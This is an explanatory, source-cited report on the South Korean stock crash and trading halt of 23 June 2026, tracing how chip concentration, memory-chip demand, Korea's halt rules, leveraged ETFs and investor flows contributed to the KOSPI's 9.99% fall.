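# The AI chip-stock sell-off and KOSPI trading halt of 23 June 2026

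## The index, the chips and the rules for halting trade

On Tuesday 23 June 2026 the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index, fell 9.99%, from a record close of 9,114.55 the day before to 8,203.84. Jun (2026) reported in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* that the Korea Exchange, which runs the market, halted trading for 20 minutes at about 14:33, and that the market's two largest companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, closed 12.31% and 12.47% lower. Chip stocks elsewhere also fell, through to the close in New York that night.

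Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips, and by 2026 demand from the builders of AI data centres had more effect on the price of those chips than demand from any other customers. Investors may therefore have sold because they had begun to doubt the demand for AI hardware. Other possible causes were too many investors holding the same few shares, forced selling by a new kind of fund as the market fell, and the prospect of higher US interest rates. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of the index, memory chips and the rules for halting trade in Korea.

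### Two companies, half an index

The KOSPI covers the stocks on the Korea Exchange's main board, 946 of them in June 2026. It weights each by market value (share price times number of shares), so a few very large companies can outweigh hundreds of others. A second index, the KOSDAQ, covers a separate market of smaller companies. On 19 June, Samsung Electronics was worth 2,069 trillion won and SK hynix 1,969 trillion, roughly $1.3 trillion each. Financial News' *If You Exclude Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, It's a Bear Market* (2026) put their joint share of the KOSPI's total value at 54.6%. At that share, if both companies fall 10% and nothing else moves, the index loses about 5.5%. On 23 June, their losses accounted for nearly seven of the ten percentage points the index lost.

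At the start of the year their share had been only 35.2%. By 2 June their combined value had tripled, from 1,254 trillion won to 3,790 trillion, and the figures in Financial News' *Semiconductor Rally Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) imply that they accounted for about 70% of the market's gain in value over those five months. The index had more than doubled since New Year, yet 555 of its 947 stocks had fallen.

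The gap between the two big chipmakers and the rest of the market widened in June. On 18 June, when the KOSPI first closed above 9,000, The Star's *South Korea's KOSPI index tops 9,000 as chipmakers hit records* (2026) reported that 109 stocks rose and 791 fell. Samsung Electronics gained 4.62% and SK hynix 6.51%. Given their weights, those gains alone would have lifted the index by nearly 3%, but the rest of the market reduced the rise to 2.25%. According to Financial News, securities firms estimated that the KOSPI without the two companies fell from about 4,245 to about 4,110 between 1 and 19 June, while the full index rose 6.8%.

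The two companies also earned a large part of the profits of all KOSPI companies, so their weight in the index does not prove there was a bubble. Lee Jeong-bin of Shinhan Securities still regarded chips as a core sector in early June because of those profits. But anyone who bought the index that month was mostly betting on one product.

### Why AI made memory scarce

DRAM is the working memory of servers, computers and phones, where a processor keeps the data it is currently using. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked in several layers right beside an AI processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Memory makers built the HBM4 generation for Nvidia's Rubin processors, and New Kerala's *SK hynix Overtakes Samsung in Market Cap for First Time* (2026) noted that SK hynix had already begun shipping samples of a 12-layer successor, HBM4E.

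SK hynix took about 58% of the world's HBM revenue, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited in *SK Hynix briefly tops Samsung as Korea's most valuable company* (Gordon, 2026). It was also the exclusive HBM supplier for Hopper and Blackwell, the two generations of Nvidia processor before Rubin. Samsung, which was slower to enter the AI market, came second, and the American company Micron came third.

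AI data centres also need plenty of ordinary DRAM. AI processors do most of the computation in training a large model, but running the finished model for users (inference) also takes general-purpose servers, and Evertiq (2026) reported that cloud companies were widening their memory orders accordingly. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, add to the need because conventional processors, which use ordinary DRAM, have to coordinate those steps. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a move from about one conventional processor for every four AI processors towards equal numbers of each.

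Supply could not keep up with demand. HBM and ordinary DRAM share the same factory capacity, and the *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) from TrendForce, a research firm that tracks memory prices, attributed the shortage of capacity for ordinary DRAM to makers' focus on HBM. TrendForce expected no significant new capacity before the second half of 2028. Makers' inventories were extremely low, and any extra supply went first to AI servers, which left computer and phone makers short. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 58 to 63% in the second quarter of 2026. By June the shortage was reaching consumers. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company planned to raise its prices to cover the cost of memory and storage.

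HBM contract prices fell in 2026, according to a TrendForce analysis that GMT8 Press republished. This held back the average price of SK hynix's products because HBM made up a larger share of its shipments than of its rivals'. Ordinary DRAM prices, however, rose steeply. The profits of early 2026 therefore depended less on HBM, and more on a general memory shortage, than the talk about HBM might suggest. A slowdown in data-centre building could end that shortage, because fewer HBM orders would free capacity for ordinary DRAM just as orders for ordinary DRAM weakened too.

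A memory plant costs about as much to run when chip prices are high as when they are low, so most of a price rise becomes profit. SK hynix made an operating profit of 37.6 trillion won ($25.4 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, five times the figure a year earlier and 72% of its revenue, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix posts fivefold profit surge in Q1, beats estimates*. Its operating profit in the previous quarter was 19.2 trillion won. In a statement reposted by Tirto, the company credited investment in AI infrastructure and sales of HBM and high-capacity server DRAM.

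Analysts were still raising their forecasts in the week before the fall on 23 June. Their average estimate of Samsung Electronics' second-quarter operating profit rose from 84.1 trillion won to 87.2 trillion within a month.

### The climb to 9,114.55

The KOSPI fell almost 10% in 2024, a year that ended with President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, and closed the year at 2,399.49. It ended 2025 at 4,214.17. The Korea Times' *Korean stock market finishes 2025 on high note* (2025) ranked that gain of 75.62% as the index's third-largest in a calendar year, behind those of 1987 and 1999, during the dot-com boom. One cause was AI demand for chips. Another was that Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, strengthened shareholders' rights to raise the low valuations of Korean companies.

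Brokers' forecasts for 2026 ran from 3,500 to 5,500, but the index rose above that range within two months. Kim, in *KOSPI Breaks Through 9,000 Mark for the First Time in History*, dates the first close above 5,000 to 27 January, above 6,000 to 25 February, above 7,000 to 6 May and above 8,000 to 26 May. The index passed 9,000 just over three weeks later. When it passed 8,000, the Korea Exchange cited strong earnings and rising investment at global technology companies and, as DigitalToday reported, medium- and long-term supply contracts for memory. These contracts mattered to investors because the memory business had always swung between booms and gluts, and long-term commitments from customers make a glut less likely.

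Forecasters were very optimistic. The Korea Times' *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs raised its target for the index from 9,000 to 12,000 on 3 June. At the end of 2025, before the index more than doubled, Choi Kwang-hyuk, an analyst at LS Securities, had warned that fears of an AI bubble could lead foreign investors to sell heavily and that, with valuations already high, any shock might hit the market hard.

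On Monday 22 June the KOSPI closed at 9,114.55, up 116% since New Year and nearly four times its level at the end of 2024. SK hynix rose 5.6% that day and overtook Samsung Electronics as the country's most valuable listed company, with a market value of 2,080.4 trillion won against Samsung's 2,066.7 trillion. SK hynix shares had gained 340% since the start of the year, according to Profit's *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung as South Korea's most valuable listed company* (2026). Samsung disputed the ranking and wanted its total to include its preferred shares, a separate class that normally carries no vote, according to Arab Times' *SK Hynix Overtakes Samsung as South Korea's Most Valuable Listed Company* (2026).

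### The sidecar and the circuit breaker

Korea has two rules for interrupting trade when prices move too fast. The milder one, the sidecar, delays computer-placed basket orders for five minutes. Price moves in the futures market, where investors trade contracts on the future level of an index, trigger it. When futures fall below the value of the shares in the index, a trader can buy the cheaper futures, sell the more expensive shares and keep the difference, and that selling pushes share prices down too. Korea Exchange's *Program trading* classifies these paired trades as program trading, along with any one investor's simultaneous trading in more than 15 KOSPI stocks.

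If futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, move more than 5% and stay there for one minute, the exchange triggers a "sidecar", which freezes program sell orders after a fall or program buy orders after a rise. Five minutes later, it releases them in the order they arrived. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that futures trading and individual investors' ordinary orders continue during the freeze. For a sidecar on the KOSDAQ, Korea Exchange requires KOSDAQ 150 futures to move at least 6% and the KOSDAQ 150 index itself to move at least 3%, with both moves lasting through the same minute. A KOSPI sidecar can apply only once a day and, according to DigitalToday, cannot start in the first five or last forty minutes of the session.

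The circuit breaker halts trading across the whole market, and only a fall can trigger it. Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* sets three stages, each measured from the previous day's close. The first stage is a fall of 8%, so after the previous close of 9,114.55, the threshold for 23 June was about 8,385.

| Stage | Fall from previous close | KOSPI level on 23 June | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
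| 1 | 8% | 8,385.4 | 20-minute stop, then a 10-minute auction |
| 2 | 15% | 7,747.4 | 20-minute stop, then a 10-minute auction |
| 3 | 20% | 7,291.6 | Market closes for the day |

The index must stay below the threshold for one minute to trigger a halt. The second and third stages also require a further drop of 1% from the level at which the previous stage began. Each stage can occur only once a day. The first two cannot start after 14:50 in a session that ends at 15:30, so that the exchange has time to settle closing prices. The halt on 23 June began 17 minutes before that cutoff.

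During a first- or second-stage halt, investors can cancel existing orders but cannot enter new ones. Trading in futures and options on the shares also stops. After the 20-minute halt, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes and matches them all at a single price, so continuous trading is suspended for half an hour in total. Korea Exchange describes this auction in its KOSDAQ rules, and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the same sequence for both markets.

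The KOSDAQ's rules for halting trade have the same three stages. On 23 June the index closed at 891.52, down 7.94% and 0.59 points above the first-stage threshold of 890.93.

### Funds that double a single stock

A leveraged ETF is an exchange-traded fund designed to deliver a multiple, usually two times, of the daily return of an index or a single stock. To do this, it must buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Korea's first single-stock leveraged ETFs were listed on 27 May 2026, less than four weeks before the crash. Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, counts sixteen of them, all tied to Samsung Electronics or SK hynix.

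The government had to change the law to allow the funds. According to Financial News' *Even the Enforcement Decree Was Amended to Open Up ETFs* (2026), the Financial Services Commission, which makes Korea's financial rules, began the work in January and amended the enforcement decree of the Capital Markets Act in April, and the Korea Exchange then adjusted its listing rules. The funds' combined assets began at 4.3 trillion won and, by Zhao's figures, reached 14 trillion within three weeks.

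Officials were uneasy about the new products before the market fell. They had warned investors by 18 June, the day the KOSPI passed 9,000. On 22 June, when the index was at its record, Lee Chan-jin, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service, admitted that the authorities had prepared the launch in a hurry and said he regretted not blocking it.

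## How prices fell from Seoul to New York

In June, Seoul is 13 hours ahead of New York, so Korean trading on Tuesday 23 June began on Monday evening New York time, four hours after the US session had closed. Investors in Seoul already knew how that session had gone.

| Seoul time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 05:00 | Mon 16:00 | New York closes, with the Nasdaq Composite down 1.3% and chip stocks at a record |
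| 09:00 | 20:00 | KOSPI opens at 9,083.54, down 0.34% |
| about 09:20 | 20:20 | Steady decline begins |
| 11:37 | 22:37 | KOSDAQ sidecar |
| 11:40 | 22:40 | KOSPI sidecar |
| 14:33 | Tue 01:33 | Circuit breaker stops KOSPI trading, index down 8.07% |
| about 15:04 | 02:04 | Continuous trading resumes |
| 15:30 | 02:30 | KOSPI closes at 8,203.84, down 9.99% |
| 16:00 | 03:00 | The main European exchanges open |
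| 22:30 | 09:30 | New York opens |
| Wed 05:00 | 16:00 | New York closes, with chip stocks down 7.9% |

### Monday's losses in New York

Shares in the big American technology companies fell on Monday, but chipmakers' shares did not. Korea Economic Daily's *Nasdaq Falls 1.3% as Alphabet, Amazon Slide; Dow Rises* reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 1.32% to close at 26,166.60. The S&P 500 lost 0.37%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 0.29%. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 4.99%. Amazon fell 4.75% and Meta 2.32%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. All three are hyperscalers, companies that build very large data centres and buy AI chips in bulk.

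SpaceX, which had gone public that month, fell 16.4%, its largest one-day drop. RTHK's *Tech sector weakness drags S&P 500, Nasdaq* (2026) reported that this weighed heavily on the Nasdaq Composite, which helps explain why it fell much further than the S&P 500.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the most quoted index of US-listed chip stocks, closed at a record high in the same session, according to RTTNews' *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Shows Another Significant Move To The Downside* (2026). Investors in Seoul woke to that record and to losses in the shares of companies that buy AI chips.

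### From the opening to the halt

The KOSPI opened calmly at 9,083.54, only 31 points below Monday's record close, and then rose to 9,175.45, its high for the day and 0.67% above that record. Asia Business Daily's *'Black Tuesday'* dates the start of a steady decline to about 9:20.

By late morning the decline was steep enough to trigger the five-minute sidecars in both markets. The KOSDAQ's came at 11:37 and the KOSPI's at 11:40:44, when KOSPI 200 futures were down 5.12%, according to Financial News' *"KOSPI turns pale"... Sell-side circuit breaker triggered* (2026). Jun and Asia Business Daily also give 11:37 for the KOSDAQ sidecar. Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Suffers ‘Black Tuesday,’ Plunges 9.99%* puts it at 9:06:02, which is very unlikely because the KOSDAQ opened only 1.01% lower, far from the fall that a sidecar requires.

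The KOSPI did not recover in the afternoon. At 14:20 it stood at 8,436.83, down 7.44%, and at 14:33:43 the Korea Exchange stopped trading. *"It’s falling too fast"... Circuit breaker triggered as KOSPI plunges* (Lim, 2026) correctly gives the loss at that moment as 8.07%, but lists the index level as 9,114.55, which was Monday's close. A fall of 8.07% from that close would put the index at about 8,379.

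### Sixteen minutes of ordinary trading

DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes* (2026) reports that trading resumed at 14:53, but the exchange was then only starting to collect orders for the ten-minute auction that follows a halt. Continuous trading could not restart until about 15:03:43, and it ended at 15:20, when the closing auction began. Investors therefore had a little over 16 minutes to trade at prices they could see.

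Over the two auctions and those 16 minutes, the index fell another 175 points, almost a fifth of the day's loss. It lost about 2.1 points a minute from the opening to the halt and about 3.1 a minute from the halt to the close, even counting the half hour without continuous trading.

Samsung Electronics fell the most in the last hour or so of trading, when it took about a third of its loss for the day. Financial News reported in the afternoon that Samsung was down 8.06% and SK hynix 10.59%. They closed down 12.31% and 12.47%. Each company made up about 27% of the index, so Samsung alone accounts for nearly half of the 2.55 percentage points that the KOSPI lost after 14:20.

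The KOSPI officially closed at 8,203.84, down 910.71 points. Korea Economic Daily put the close 0.22 points higher, at 8,204.06, and the loss at 910.49. Its KOSDAQ close is also slightly high, so both closes probably date from just before the exchange settled the final prices.

### A record in points, fifth in percent

At the time, this was the KOSPI's largest one-day fall in points, and Asia Business Daily ranked it fifth in percentage terms. The largest percentage fall on its list was 12.06% on 4 March 2026, after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

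The two rankings differ because the index was so much higher in June. A 12.06% fall equals 910 points only from a starting level of about 7,550, and the KOSPI did not close above 7,000 until May. At the end of 2024, when the index was at 2,399, a 9.99% fall would have been 240 points. The percentage measures what shareholders lost, so fifth place is the fairer description.

Korea Economic Daily counted the circuit-breaker halt as the tenth in the KOSPI's history and the fourth of 2026. Even after the fall, the index was up 95% since New Year.

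### How much came from two companies

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix began Tuesday with a combined market value of 4,147 trillion won. Korea Economic Daily put their closing values at about 1,812 trillion won for Samsung and 1,820 trillion for SK hynix, which works out to a combined loss of about 515 trillion won, or $335 billion. SK hynix kept the top spot by market value, which it had taken on Monday, with a 0.5% lead over Samsung.

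They contributed about 6.8 percentage points of the index's 9.99% fall that day, based on their 54.6% share of its value on 19 June and their average loss of 12.4%. If their share is rounded to one half, the contribution is 6.2 points.

That leaves about 3.2 points for the other 944 stocks. They made up 45.4% of the index, so they must have fallen by about 7.1% on average, weighted by size (7.6% if they made up half of it). The KOSDAQ, which contains neither of the two companies, fell 7.94%.

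Concentration made the fall much larger but does not explain all of it. If every other stock had held its price, the KOSPI would have lost about 6.8%, too little to trigger the circuit breaker.

The 7% fall in other stocks is also odd because most Korean stocks had not rallied in June. The KOSPI without the two chipmakers had already slipped that month, and the KOSDAQ closed at its lowest level of the year one day after the KOSPI's all-time high.

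Some of these companies were closely tied to the two chipmakers. Hanmi Semiconductor, which makes machines for assembling HBM, fell 14.4%. On the KOSDAQ, Asia Business Daily listed losses of 17.3% at the chip designer Jeju Semiconductor, 14% at the equipment makers TES and Techwing, 13.5% at Eugene Technology and 12.9% at Wonik IPS. Samsung C&T, which owns shares in Samsung Electronics, fell 12.5%.

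Carmakers, which are less clearly tied to AI chips, also fell. Hyundai Motor lost 12.05%, almost exactly as much as Samsung Electronics, and Kia lost 9.25%. Construction stocks fell 9.75%, and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries fell 7.55%. Every industry sector on the main board ended lower.

The selling was uneven, however. Xinhua reported that the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics fell only 1.70% and Hanwha Aerospace fell 4.62%. Shinhan Financial Group, a bank, rose 0.2%, the only gain Asia Business Daily found among the main board's largest companies.

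### Tokyo and Europe

Tokyo's market trades during the same hours as Seoul's but fell much less. The Nikkei 225 lost 3.55%, ending a run of eight daily gains (Ananthu, 2026, *Dow slips 45 points as tech sell-off deepens*).

The main European exchanges opened half an hour after Seoul closed, when traders could see the full Korean fall, but their losses were fairly small. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* gives a loss of 1.25% for the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies, and 0.81% for Germany's DAX. Amsterdam, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is listed, fell 1.60%, the most of any European market in Newsquawk's list. London fell 0.09%, and Swiss shares rose.

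### New York on Tuesday

By about 13:00 in New York, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down 6.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4%, according to Hyerczyk (2026). Both fell further in the afternoon. The chip index closed down 7.9%, according to Chauhan's *Chip stocks plunge, but bargain-hunters limit scale of tech rout* and most other accounts. RTTNews reported a 7.6% fall, but it published nine minutes after the close and probably used an unsettled value. Chauhan noted that even after the day's fall, the index was up 72% since 30 March.

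The table groups the day's share moves in both countries by what each company sells. The American figures come from Chauhan, Briefing.com's *Semiconductors slide ahead of Micron's earnings, broader market shows resilience* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower on chips sell-off* and Couto's *US Stocks Close Lower on Tech Selloff* (2026).

| Business | Share moves on 23 June |
|---|---|
| Memory and storage | Sandisk −13.6%, Micron −13.2%, SK hynix −12.5%, Samsung Electronics −12.3%, Western Digital −8.5% |
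| Chipmaking equipment | Hanmi Semiconductor −14.4%, TES −14.0%, Wonik IPS −12.9%, Lam Research −9.3% |
| Processors and other chips | Marvell −9.4%, Qualcomm −8.0%, AMD −5.8%, Nvidia −4.1%, Broadcom −3.1% |
| Power and cooling equipment | Vertiv −11.1%, GE Vernova −8.2% |
| Data-centre builders | Oracle −5.8%, Alphabet −0.8%, Microsoft +1.8% |

Outside technology, it was an ordinary day for US stocks. The S&P 500 fell 1.44% to 7,365.46, but a version that weights every company equally fell only 0.4%. Six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose, led by makers of food and household goods with a gain of 1.78%, while technology lost 3.66%. A 5% rise in IBM helped limit the Dow's loss to 0.09%. On the Nasdaq, 2,181 stocks rose and 2,636 fell, according to The Star's *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears*. Trading volume across US exchanges was only 7% above its recent average.

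### Which Nasdaq fell by how much

Accounts of the day give falls of 2.2%, 2.6% and 3.3% for "the Nasdaq" because they use the name for different things. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.21% to 25,587.04, the close given in KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/23/2026* (2026). Briefing.com lists the close as 25,608.03 but correctly gives the loss as 579.56 points, and subtracting that loss from Monday's close gives 25,587.04.

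The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large non-financial companies, lost 3.29%, which Couto rounds to 3.3%. *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop As Broader Tech And AI Selloff Continues* (Nayar, 2026) reports a close of 29,347.27, and Newsquawk reports 29,347. The Nasdaq Composite fell less, partly because it includes thousands of smaller companies.

The 2.6% figure is for US100, the name some brokers give to their own contract on the Nasdaq-100. These contracts trade for most of the day and night, so the change a broker displays depends on the starting time it uses. The official figure for the index itself is 3.29%.

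### What the order and breadth of the falls suggest

Monday's losses in New York are a weak explanation for Tuesday's in Seoul. Investors who saw the fall in Alphabet and Amazon as bad news for memory makers could have sold at the Korean opening, but the KOSPI opened almost unchanged and then rose. American investors had the same news during Monday's session and pushed chip stocks to a record. Investors could still have taken a few hours to change their minds, or changed them because of something they read during the Korean morning.

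Higher interest rates are an unlikely immediate trigger for Tuesday's sell-off. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell 0.016 percentage points to 4.493%, and the two-year yield fell more, according to Newsquawk. Shares in property companies and utilities, which usually suffer when investors expect higher rates, rose 1.35% and 0.83% respectively. However, yields had risen after the Federal Reserve's meeting the week before, which may have left expensive shares more vulnerable to any shock.

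The won weakened by only 2.1 per dollar, about 0.14%, on a day when the stock market lost a tenth of its value. This does not suggest that investors were abandoning Korea as a country, though the exchange rate is only a rough guide because foreigners who sell shares can keep the proceeds in won for a while.

In the US on Tuesday, the hyperscalers' suppliers fell while Microsoft rose. This is consistent with doubt about AI demand, since lower spending by hyperscalers would reduce their suppliers' sales but save the hyperscalers cash. That doubt alone doesn't explain why Nvidia, which depends on AI spending more directly than almost any other company, lost less than a third as much as Micron. Memory makers may have fallen further because their largely fixed costs make their profits swing more with demand. Another possible explanation is that memory stocks had risen the most that year, so investors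 who wanted to take profits or cut a crowded position had the most to sell there. Both explanations predict the same ranking of losses.

Micron also fell after its Korean competitors, and by about as much. American traders may have copied the Korean prices, since the three companies sell much the same product, or they may have acted on the same worry as the Korean sellers. The order of events does not show which, but it is evidence against any explanation that begins in New York on Tuesday, because Seoul had closed seven hours before New York opened.

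The falls in Hyundai Motor and Korean builders are the strongest sign in the price record that something besides a new view of AI helped drive the selling in Seoul. Investors in New York sold chip stocks and bought food companies, while those in Seoul sold nearly everything, and faster towards the close. Investors who had to raise cash, or funds that had to sell as prices fell, would produce that pattern, but so would frightened investors selling by choice, and share prices alone do not identify the sellers.

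## Who held, sold and bought

A crowded trade is one that many investors hold at once, often with borrowed money. The price rises while they are buying. When some of them want to sell, most potential buyers already own as much as they want, so the sellers have to accept much lower prices. Lenders may then demand their money back, forcing investors who borrowed to sell too. If this happened in Seoul on 23 June, holdings of chip stocks and the loans used to buy them should have been unusually large beforehand, and the investors with those holdings should have been the ones selling that day.

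### Two counts of one day's trading

The Korea Exchange sorts investors into individuals, foreigners and institutions and publishes each group's sales minus its purchases. Asia Business Daily reports that on 23 June foreigners sold a net 4.10 trillion won of KOSPI shares and institutions a net 4.51 trillion, while individuals bought a net 8.52 trillion. Jun gives larger figures, with foreigners selling 5.79 trillion won ($3.8 billion) and individuals buying a record 11.11 trillion.

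Jun's count also includes trades on Nextrade, a second venue where investors can trade many of the same shares. Subtracting the count without Nextrade from Jun's leaves about 1.7 trillion won of net selling by foreigners on Nextrade and 2.6 trillion won of net buying by individuals. Park's count, in *The Backlash from Semiconductor Overconcentration… KOSPI Plummets 9.99%, Triggering Circuit Breaker*, is so close to Jun's that it almost certainly includes Nextrade too. The two counts may differ slightly because Jun and Park took their figures at different times, as Nextrade stays open into the evening.

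| Net trade in KOSPI shares, trillion won | Foreigners | Institutions | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Exchange only (Asia Business Daily) | −4.10 | −4.51 | +8.52 |
| With Nextrade (Jun) | −5.79 | | +11.11 |
| Probably with Nextrade (Park) | −5.70 | −5.83 | +11.42 |

Every sale has a buyer, so the groups' totals must balance (companies outside the three groups account for a small remainder). The fall in prices shows that the sellers were in more of a hurry than the buyers. Foreigners and institutions kept accepting lower prices, and individuals bought from them.

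These are also net figures. Park puts the day's total trading at 59.9 trillion won, so individuals' net purchases were between a seventh and a fifth of that, and many individuals must have been selling to other individuals. The KOSPI as a whole lost about 740 trillion won in market value, some 64 times the net sales by foreigners and institutions on the wider count. The loss can be so much larger than the sales because a few trades at a lower price are enough to revalue every share in a company, including those that nobody tried to sell.

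### Whose money the sellers were trading

"Institutions" in the Korean figures means pension funds, insurers, banks, asset managers and brokerages. Some of their trades have nothing to do with their view of chip stocks. A leveraged ETF has to sell as its stock falls, and a brokerage that makes a market in the ETF buys or sells the stock to hedge its own position. Both kinds of sale count as institutional, although the ETF's owners are mostly individuals. Some of the 4.51 trillion won that institutions sold may therefore have been individuals' money, even as other individuals were buying.

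The foreign figure has the same problem. Many leveraged funds get their exposure through a total return swap, a contract in which a bank pays the fund the return on a stock in exchange for a fee. The bank usually buys the stock to protect itself, and sells when the fund reduces its exposure. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, found that global banks hedging such swaps had traded Korean shares, futures and options, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of Korea flags chipmaker-linked derivatives*. If a foreign bank sells SK hynix shares because a leveraged fund in Hong Kong has reduced its exposure, the Korean figures record the sale as foreign.

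These overseas funds were large by June. Hedgeweek reports that the market value of Hong Kong's leveraged ETFs on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix grew more than twentyfold in the first half of 2026. Yang's *韩国成全球AI交易“高压锅”* cites a JPMorgan figure of about $50 billion for all leveraged ETFs tied to Korean shares. The sixteen single-stock funds in Seoul held only about $9 billion.

According to Park's figures, program traders, who deal in whole baskets of shares, sold a net 6.68 trillion won. If foreigners and institutions placed all of those orders, baskets made up 58% of their net selling. Basket selling would help to explain why carmakers fell along with chipmakers, because a basket of large Korean companies contains Hyundai Motor as well as SK hynix. It is also consistent with the 10.31% fall in large companies' shares, against 5.54% for medium-sized companies and 4.41% for small ones.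 But an investor who had lost faith in AI chips might have sold a basket too, since more than half of it was Samsung Electronics and SK hynix.

On the KOSDAQ, the buyers and sellers were reversed. Asia Business Daily reports that individuals sold a net 398 billion won there, while foreigners bought 259 billion and institutions 132 billion, and the index still fell steeply. So foreigners were not selling across the whole Korean market. The selling pressure on smaller companies came from individuals, some of whom may have been raising cash to buy the big chipmakers or to repay loans.

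Heavy foreign selling was not new either. Foreigners took $77.84 billion out of Korean shares between January and May, including a record $31.83 billion in May, according to The Herald Business' *Foreign equity outflows hit $77.84 billion through May* (2026). Foreign net selling on 23 June was roughly twice the daily average for May, but the KOSPI had climbed steeply in May despite the foreign selling because other investors were keen enough to buy.

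The Bank of Korea's September report described much of this selling as technical, according to the summary in *반도체주 쏠림에 주가 변동성 ↑* (Hong, 2026). Korean shares had risen more than those in other large markets, so foreigners took profits and cut holdings that had become too large a share of their portfolios. An investor with a limit on Korean shares has to sell after a large rise, even if they expect AI demand to keep growing. The flow figures don't distinguish such a sale from one by an investor who expects a glut of memory chips.

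### How crowded were chip stocks?

In Bank of America's monthly survey of several hundred fund managers, 80% named owning chip stocks as the most crowded trade in June, a record for the survey at the time (investingLive, 2026). Owning the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, came second with 12%. The share naming chip stocks had been 24% in April and 73% in May (Trustnet, 2026).

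The question is about what other people own, so the answers are opinions about crowding rather than measurements of it. They are also little help with timing. Anyone who sold Korean chipmakers on the May result missed most of the climb to 9,000. Newsquawk's *BofA's July Global Fund Manager Survey says sentiment has turned bullish* reports that 82% still gave the same answer in July, after the June fall.

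Goldman Sachs has better evidence because, as a prime broker, it lends to hedge funds and keeps their securities, so it can see what they own. Chipmakers and makers of chip equipment made up about 10% of these clients' net holdings at the start of 2026 and a record of about 24% in June, according to Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026). Over the previous year the funds had moved decisively into memory stocks. This is much closer to proof of crowding, although a holding also grows when its price rises. Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026) reported on 22 May that hedge funds were taking profits on chip stocks. They could sell some shares and still hold a record amount if prices rose faster than they sold.

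In the United States, technology, including chips, was the sector hedge funds sold most in each of the four weeks to 3 July, according to a Goldman Sachs note reported by Mackenzie (2026) in *Hedge funds dumped chip stocks for a fourth week*. That run started in the week of 8 June, two weeks before the fall in Seoul. The figures cover only American shares, and some of the sales may have been new bets on a fall rather than exits from old positions. Even so, they are the clearest sign that large holders of AI stocks had begun to get out while the KOSPI was still setting records.

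The crowding in Korea is visible in the KOSPI itself, where by June practically all of the gains came from Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. *三星电子和SK海力士占99%，韩国央行复盘股市“史诗级波动”* (Pan, 2026) reports the Bank of Korea's estimates that the two companies contributed 73.2% of the index's rise from 6,000 to 7,000, 94.6% from 7,000 to 8,000, and 99% from 8,000 to 9,000.

### Individuals' loans

Individual investors in Korea can buy shares with margin loans from brokerages, which hold the shares as collateral. These loans grew from 27.3 trillion won at the end of 2025 to 38.48 trillion on 19 June, a record at the time, according to Financial News' *I Want to Make Some Money Too* (2026). Loans for Samsung Electronics and SK hynix shares grew much faster, from 2.5 trillion won to 9.1 trillion on 18 June, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Retail Investors Pile Into Samsung, SK Hynix With Leverage*.

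Margin loans on KOSPI stocks had fallen as a share of the market's value, though, from about 0.48% at the end of 2025 to about 0.40% on 19 June, because share prices had risen even faster than the loans. For the two chipmakers, the ratio edged up from 0.20% to 0.23%. In *KOSPI Plunges Nearly 10% After Regulator Warns on Leveraged ETFs* (Kim, 2026), Alexander Redman, chief equity strategist at the brokerage CLSA, called the ratio small but still thought individuals were "in the driving seat" because so many of them used margin. He has a point, since a day's price move depends on the amount for sale that day, and lenders can make many borrowers sell at once.

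Brokerages make forced sales in the days after a fall, not on the day itself. When the collateral for a margin loan becomes too small, the brokerage gives the borrower a chance to add more and, if the borrower does not, sells the shares on the second trading day after the shortfall, according to Financial News' *A KRW 3 Trillion Forced Sale?* (2026). Individuals can also buy shares with a part payment and owe the rest two trading days later. If they fail to pay, the brokerage typically sells the shares on the following day, as Financial News (2026) explained after an earlier fall in June.

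Forced sales on 23 June would therefore have come from collateral shortfalls on 19 June or unpaid purchases made on 18 June. The KOSPI hardly moved between those dates, although shares in smaller companies had been falling. On 19 June brokerages sold 23.4 billion won of shares that customers had failed to pay for, about 0.3% of what foreigners and institutions sold on the Korea Exchange on the day of the crash. Even several times that amount would have been small compared with their selling. Some borrowers may have sold early to avoid a margin call, but individuals as a group were buying.

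The forced sales after the fall were also fairly modest. They totalled 694.6 billion won in June up to the 17th, according to Korea Economic Daily, and 969.9 billion for the whole month, according to Financial News, which leaves about 275 billion for the last nine trading days. By comparison, forced sales reached 475.1 billion won in three days after the fall early in June, according to The Herald Business. A quick rebound probably spared many borrowers this time. By 10:33 on 24 June, Samsung Electronics was up 6.8% and SK hynix nearly 4%, according to Financial News' *Still the Only One We Can Trust* (2026).

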